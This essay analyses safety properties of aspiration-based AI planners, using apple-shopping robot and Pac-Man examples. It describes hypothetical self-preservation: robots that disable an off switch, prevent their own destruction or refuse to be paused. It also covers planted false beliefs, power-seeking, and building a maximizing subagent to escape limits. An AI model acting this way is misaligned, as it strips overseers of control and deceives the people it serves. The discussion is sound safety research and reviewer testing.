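Aspiration-based planners don't maximize their evaluation metrics, but maximization can return through the secondary criteria, the reference policies or a machine the planner builds. A planner with a modest goal may also resist people who try to stop it, much as a maximizer would. The designers answer all of these objections, some more convincingly than others.

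### Minimizing a safety loss

Suppose the household accepts an average of two to three apples, and the robot strictly minimizes variance. About 35% of the policy space meets the goal, but only one of those policies, walking to the market and buying one pack, has zero variance. An instruction to bring home as many apples as possible also leaves exactly one policy. The robot therefore has no more freedom than a maximizer, and it follows the variance formula just as rigidly, even when that means locking the pantry.

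The similarity goes further if the loss adds up over the steps of a plan. In the two-day shopping plan, suppose the stall is a trip of two kilometers and the shop a trip of one, and the household wants four apples on average, whatever the price. A robot that strictly minimizes distance while meeting this target goes to the shop once on average and never to the stall. A maximizer that earns a quarter of a point per apple and loses one point per kilometer never goes to the stall either, because it values a trip there at −1.5 and both a trip to the shop and staying at home at 0. Every policy the robot might choose is also optimal for this maximizer.

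If the loss is an expected sum over steps and the aspiration is achievable, linear programming theory guarantees that the strict minimizer's policy is optimal for some weighted sum of the metrics and the loss. The user never writes down this sum, but the planner behaves as if it were maximizing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning about attributes missing from a score then also applies to hazards missing from the loss.

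The designers' best defense is to use softmin instead of strict minimization, as Dima and colleagues recommend. With an automatically set temperature, the bound of e^η limits a bad criterion's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

Another defense is the SatisfIA researchers' distinction between functions of the world, which a planner must not maximize, and functions of its policy. Their planner does maximize something at every step, since a linear program makes the free candidate's probability as large as the target permits. That seems harmless, because the program only divides probability among actions the planner has already proposed and gives the robot no reason to change its surroundings.

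But the distinction doesn't separate safe quantities from unsafe ones. The variance of the Total also depends on the policy, because it describes a whole distribution of results, and minimizing it can still lead the robot to lock the pantry. It is more useful to ask whether the robot could improve the quantity by steering the world into a different state. It could for variance, disordering potential and future entropy, but not for the randomness of its current choice.

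### Reference policies that maximize

The planner measures what it can achieve by using reference policies that are maximizers or close to it. It can calculate what a maximizer would achieve without acting like one, and it has to follow a reference policy only when its aspiration lies at the end of a range. In the apple trip, however, this can happen on every run. If the target is 2.5 apples and the robot randomizes between walking and staying at home, it has to follow the minimizing policy afterward, whichever option is chosen.

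Designers can choose more moderate reference policies, because Dima and colleagues' guarantee holds for any d + 1 memoryless ones whose simplex overlaps the aspiration set, including randomized ones. Suppose the lower reference policy takes the bus and buys a second pack one time in four, while the upper one walks and buys a second pack three times in four. The range for walking shrinks from 3–6 apples to 3.75–5.25, so a robot that walks no longer has to buy the minimum or the maximum.

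This moderation can make outcomes less predictable. If the target is three apples, the original planner can walk and buy one pack, which yields exactly three every time. With the moderate references, a robot that walks must aim for at least 3.75 on average. If it balances this by staying at home one time in five, it brings home no apples 20% of the time, three 60% of the time and six 20% of the time. The variance rises from 0 to 3.6 because the moderate references exclude the most predictable policy, which is at the end of a range.

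### Building a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong objected in 2011 that a satisficer can meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. Building a separate maximizer would meet the threshold just as well.

An upper limit on the aspiration does not rule this out, even though a maximizer would overshoot it, because the limit applies to the average. Suppose a maximizing machine would strip an orchard of 1,000 apples, and the household wants exactly four on average. The robot could build the machine on four trips in 1,000 and do nothing on the others. As with the coin toss between extremes, the robot needs a secondary criterion to reject this plan. Variance is a good choice here, since the plan has a variance of 3,984.

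Penalizing variance doesn't discourage the robot from building a machine that maximizes accuracy. If the robot builds a helper whose only aim is to make the harvest exactly four, the plan can have zero variance, and the helper may lock every pantry on the street to meet that aim. The robot would need a measure of disruption to reject this plan, and subagents can get around some of those measures.

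The SatisfIA researchers assume that designers hard-code the decision algorithm instead of letting training produce it. This protects against a planner that rewrites itself, provided it cannot edit its own code, but not against one that delegates the work. The researchers acknowledge that outsourcing makes maximization harder to rule out.

The algorithm's details also matter for goals without an upper limit. With one metric, a designer could rescale the whole aspiration interval between ranges, which Dima and colleagues describe as a way to get quantilizer-like behavior. If a household asks for at least two apples, the robot would then have an aspiration of 3 to 6 when the bus arrives, so it may buy two packs every time. Under the standard method, the aspiration would be 3.5 to 5.5, which rules out always buying the maximum.

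### The retargetability theorem

Even without building anything, an agent might tend to seek power because power makes more outcomes available to it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that this tendency doesn't require maximization.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires survival. Surviving counts as seeking power here because it keeps more outcomes available.

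The general theorem concerns any decision rule with an adjustable parameter θ, such as a utility function. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the rule leads to an outcome in the set X, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The orbit of θ consists of every parameter that results from reshuffling its values, like the six orders in the example. A rule is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for every θ in an orbit that makes A more likely than B, there are n reshufflings that meet three conditions:

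- each of them makes B more likely than A;
- each produces a parameter that the rule allows;
- different reshufflings never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Every orbit then satisfies

#{θ : p(B | θ) > p(A | θ)} ≥ n · #{θ : p(B | θ) < p(A | θ)},

where # is the number of parameters that meet the condition. The proof is a matter of counting, since each parameter that favors A comes with n distinct ones that favor B. In the Pac-Man example, A contains death, B contains the two fruits, and n is 2. If going right led to 500 times as many comparable outcomes as going left, at least 500 times as many utility functions would favor going right as left.

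Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency holds for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and agents that choose better outcomes with exponentially higher probability. It also holds for every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. A copy is a set of options that matches the original after certain outcomes swap labels. A rule that always picks the same outcome isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

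In an online discussion of the SatisfIA project, a commenter pointed to this paper and an earlier post in which Turner makes the same claim about rules based on expected utility. Replying about the post, Heitzig said it had no formal proof that he could find and suspected that Turner had assumed a uniformly random choice among policies. Since SatisfIA's planner uses safety criteria to choose, Heitzig didn't see how the argument applied to it.

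The published theorem doesn't assume random choice, so this reply works only in a narrower form. Secondary criteria can depend on things other than expected utility, such as how many options an action leaves open, and reshuffling the utilities doesn't change those. The theorem for rules based on expected utility therefore doesn't cover a planner with such criteria.

A planner outside the theorem may still have the tendency. The table extends the Pac-Man example to an aspiration-based planner that treats utility as its metric. In the last two rows, the planner always proposes dying as its free candidate because death has the lowest disordering potential. This corresponds to a robot that prefers to switch itself off.

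| Decision rule | Orders that favor survival | Ties | Orders that favor death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer that accepts 3 or more | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Aspiration of exactly 5, candidates drawn at random | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Aspiration of exactly 5, lowest disordering potential | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Aspiration of 2.5 to 7.5, lowest disordering potential | 0 | 4 | 2 |

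With an aspiration of exactly 5, the safety criterion does not reverse the tendency toward survival. In the four cases where death is worth 10 or 0, Pac-Man can meet the target exactly by surviving and taking the fruit worth 5, so the linear program assigns death zero probability. Widening the aspiration lets the planner choose death half the time in those cases, and the tendency disappears. A criterion against power therefore works only if the goal leaves the planner enough leeway.

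The theorem is also limited because it counts every reshuffling equally, while people give robots particular goals, such as buying a few apples. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. They also consider it less worrying if changing the parameter redirects only an agent's immediate actions, not the final outcomes.

They expect more capable learning algorithms to be easier to retarget, and illustrate this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an older learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so changing its reward can't redirect it to other rooms. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword if the values are swapped. They analyzed the game but trained no agents to test this.

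### Modest goals and the off switch

A commenter on the SatisfIA project objected that conflicting goals are the real danger, whether or not an agent maximizes. The apple trip shows when a limited goal gives a robot reason to stop people from interfering. Suppose somebody switches the robot off before it leaves on 20% of days, and the robot can disable the switch. If it never does so, it can bring home at most 4.8 apples on average. Depending on the goal, the robot may have to disable the switch on some days:

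| Goal | Minimum share of days with the switch disabled |
|---|---|
| Three apples on average | 0 |
| Five apples on average | 1/6 |
| At least three apples, with a probability of at least 0.9 | 1/2 |

None of these goals requires the maximum. The last one requires the robot to interfere most often because it must be met reliably, even though it sounds especially modest. The guarantee that the planner fulfills every achievable aspiration makes it less safe here, because the goal is achievable partly because the robot can disable the switch.

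The robot can meet the first goal without touching the switch, but strictly minimizing variance would still lead it to disable the switch, because it can then bring home exactly three apples every time. If it leaves the switch alone, the variance is at least 3.6.

The user can add an event metric that requires the probability of disabling the switch to be zero. The second and third goals become unachievable, and the planner detects this before it starts, which is an advantage of checking feasibility in advance. However, the user has to think of the switch, and a robot could also delay its owner in the hallway, which has the same effect without disabling anything.

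Heitzig agreed in the discussion that conflicting goals are a severe problem and suggested that they ultimately come from conflicts between the people who assign tasks. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan, and Heitzig expected such a jury to reject almost all maximization goals.

### Softly maximizing human power

Heitzig's later work with Ram Potham gives an AI system a quantity to increase but not fully maximize. It is therefore a useful test of how much protection soft choice offers when a designer again gives the system a function of the world to increase.

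In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design, the robot doesn't try to learn what people want. It considers many possible goals g for each person and estimates V(g), the probability that the person would attain g if they wanted it, allowing for their mistakes and limited information. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ.

With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If they can instead choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes not shared with the other, they can get any of the four outcomes with probability 1/2 and have zero bits. The measure therefore assigns more power to reliable control over a few outcomes than to weak influence over many.

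The robot combines people's power by adding up −2^(−ξW) over everyone, where ξ controls how much inequality counts. With ξ = 1, the loss of one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain in power by a second person who starts with one bit. The 2025 version then applies an exponent to the total, which also discourages large swings over time.

In the 2026 version by Heitzig and Potham, the robot chooses action a with probability proportional to 2^(β·Q(a)), where Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that follows from a. In a simple case where a person errs 10% of the time and slightly prefers prompt results to delayed ones, the robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys. It also limits how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus.

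The only experiment so far is the 2025 gridworld with the key and the locked door. It is evidence that the measure can produce helpful behavior, but it was too small to provide much evidence about safety. It had one person, one robot and no action that could raise measured power without giving the person more real power. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

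Heitzig and Potham also calculate how the robot would handle a pause button and a destroy button. In one calculation, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and has a 1% chance per step of using each available button. A fully maximizing robot enables only the pause button in most cases, but disables both buttons if the person could attain no more than about one goal without the robot. If the person is ten times less likely to use the destroy button, the robot leaves that button enabled only if the person could attain at least 92 goals without the robot.

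The 2026 version reaches a similar conclusion. For most parameter values, the robot prevents its own destruction but allows people to pause it. However, it may refuse to be paused if people would use the buttons too often or depend on it too heavily. Whether the robot allows a pause therefore depends on its estimate of how useful it is, and it might disable the pause button because it overestimates its usefulness.

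The papers describe other side effects:

- **False beliefs.** In one example, two people do best if both cooperate, but each would defect if they expected the other to cooperate. The robot makes each believe that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and each attains their goal with probability 3/4. With accurate beliefs, one would be certain to succeed and the other would have a chance of 1/3.
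- **Power for the robot.** A robot that does research may learn more than people can understand or use, and so gain more power than they do.
- **Redistribution.** The robot may shift power between people, or between the present and the future.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power. That defense assumes that the measure captures everything important about power, which they doubt. People who are deceived for their own benefit lose control, but their measured power would increase.

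Soft choice protects against such errors only if they are small. With β = 5, the value in the gridworld experiment, one extra bit of measured power makes an action 32 times as likely. If an error in the measure adds three bits to an action's measured power, that action becomes about 33,000 times as likely as an otherwise equal one. This ratio has no bound like e^η, because β stays fixed as the gap between actions grows.

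Softer choice creates a different danger. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that opens boxes of switches and hands some of the switches to a person. If the robot keeps a switch that destroys the world, it will flip it with some small probability, because soft choice never excludes an action. A robot that accounts for its own randomness will eventually stop opening boxes if later boxes contain more of these switches. A softer robot stops earlier, but is also more likely to open another box by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it were very error-prone and then act more precisely.

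The 2026 paper mentions an alternative closer to an aspiration, in which the robot pursues some other goal on condition that human power never falls below its starting level, although this might be impossible to achieve. An aspiration-based planner could not simply add human power to its metrics, because its backward calculation needs metrics whose changes depend only on states and actions, whereas what people can attain depends on the robot's own future policy.

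Both papers call for independent attempts to make the approach fail. Heitzig and Potham are particularly concerned about "wishful thinking", in which faulty training gives the robot a convenient but inaccurate world model.

### Tests a reviewer can run

A reviewer can use four tests to measure how strongly a planner exploits its criteria, without settling whether it is "really" an optimizer. No published study appears to have run any of them on an aspiration-based planner. Dima and colleagues' simulations only count the rounds needed to find reference policies, and the human-power gridworld tests whether a robot learns to help.

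**Add an action that fools the criterion.** The reviewer adds one harmful action, a decoy, that the criterion rates as safer than all the others, and records how often the planner takes it. Suppose there are 100 ordinary actions with losses spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table gives the probability of drawing the decoy when its loss is −0.1 or −9:

| Rule for choosing | Decoy with a loss of −0.1 | Decoy with a loss of −9 |
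|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1% |
| Softmin, temperature set automatically with η = 3 | 3.7% | 15% |
| Softmin, β fixed at 3 | 4.1% | Almost 100% |
| Strict minimization | 100% | 100% |

A fixed β works about as well as the automatic rule when errors are small, but it is almost equivalent to strict minimization when they are large. The reviewer should record both the candidates the planner draws and the actions it takes, because the target and the counterweights can change the probabilities. Carey's experiments with quantilizers are the nearest published equivalent because they used deliberately flawed rewards.

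Enlarging the set of actions can show whether optimization has returned, because a strict minimizer with more options is more likely to find one whose danger the criterion badly underestimates. Suppose each action's measured loss is its true loss plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Strict minimization then picks an action whose loss the criterion underestimates by an average of 1.8 with 100 actions, 2.7 with 10,000 and 3.4 with a million. Under softmin with β = 1, the average underestimate levels off at about 1.

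If the planner's average error keeps growing as the reviewer adds actions, optimization has returned. Leveling off is a good sign, but the result depends on the kind of error. With heavy-tailed errors, a softmin choice with a fixed β also starts to favor rare actions with enormous errors. The reviewer should therefore include occasional very large errors in the test.

One test is to perturb a criterion by slightly changing its weights, units or estimates. This should not greatly change the planner's behavior. Suppose two plans have losses of 1.00 and 1.01, and a slight correction swaps these values. A strict minimizer switches from the first plan to the second. With β fixed at 1, the probability of choosing the first plan falls from 50.2% to 49.8%. With the automatic temperature and η = 3, it falls from 95% to 5%.

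The automatic rule therefore does best against a powerful decoy and poorly against a trivial change, so a reviewer who ran only one of these tests could recommend the wrong setting. A designer could address both problems by fixing β and capping the odds between any two actions. In the closest published evidence, Smith and colleagues multiplied an impact signal by different factors and found that the scores of some maximizing agents changed greatly.

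**Compare extremes with uniform choice.** The reviewer records how often the planner reaches the edge of what it could do, then compares this with policies drawn uniformly from the acceptable set. In the apple trip, the extremes are no apples and six apples:

| Policy | No apples | Three apples | Six apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the extremes, average of 2.5 | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Uniform choice among policies that average 2 to 3 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
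| Planner with random candidates, target of 2.5 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| Planner that strictly minimizes variance, target of 2.5 | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Uniform choice ends at an extreme 64% of the time, so it is a weak baseline. The planner with random candidates does so 39% of the time, which suggests that keeping each action's aspiration close to the target already makes extreme results less common. Minimizing variance reduces this to 17%.

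The strict minimizer is the safest of the four by this measure, but the table covers only apples, and a robot that locked the pantry or disabled its off switch could produce the same numbers. The reviewer also has to record extreme values of quantities that neither the goal nor the criteria include, such as how many doors the robot locks and how often people manage to switch it off.
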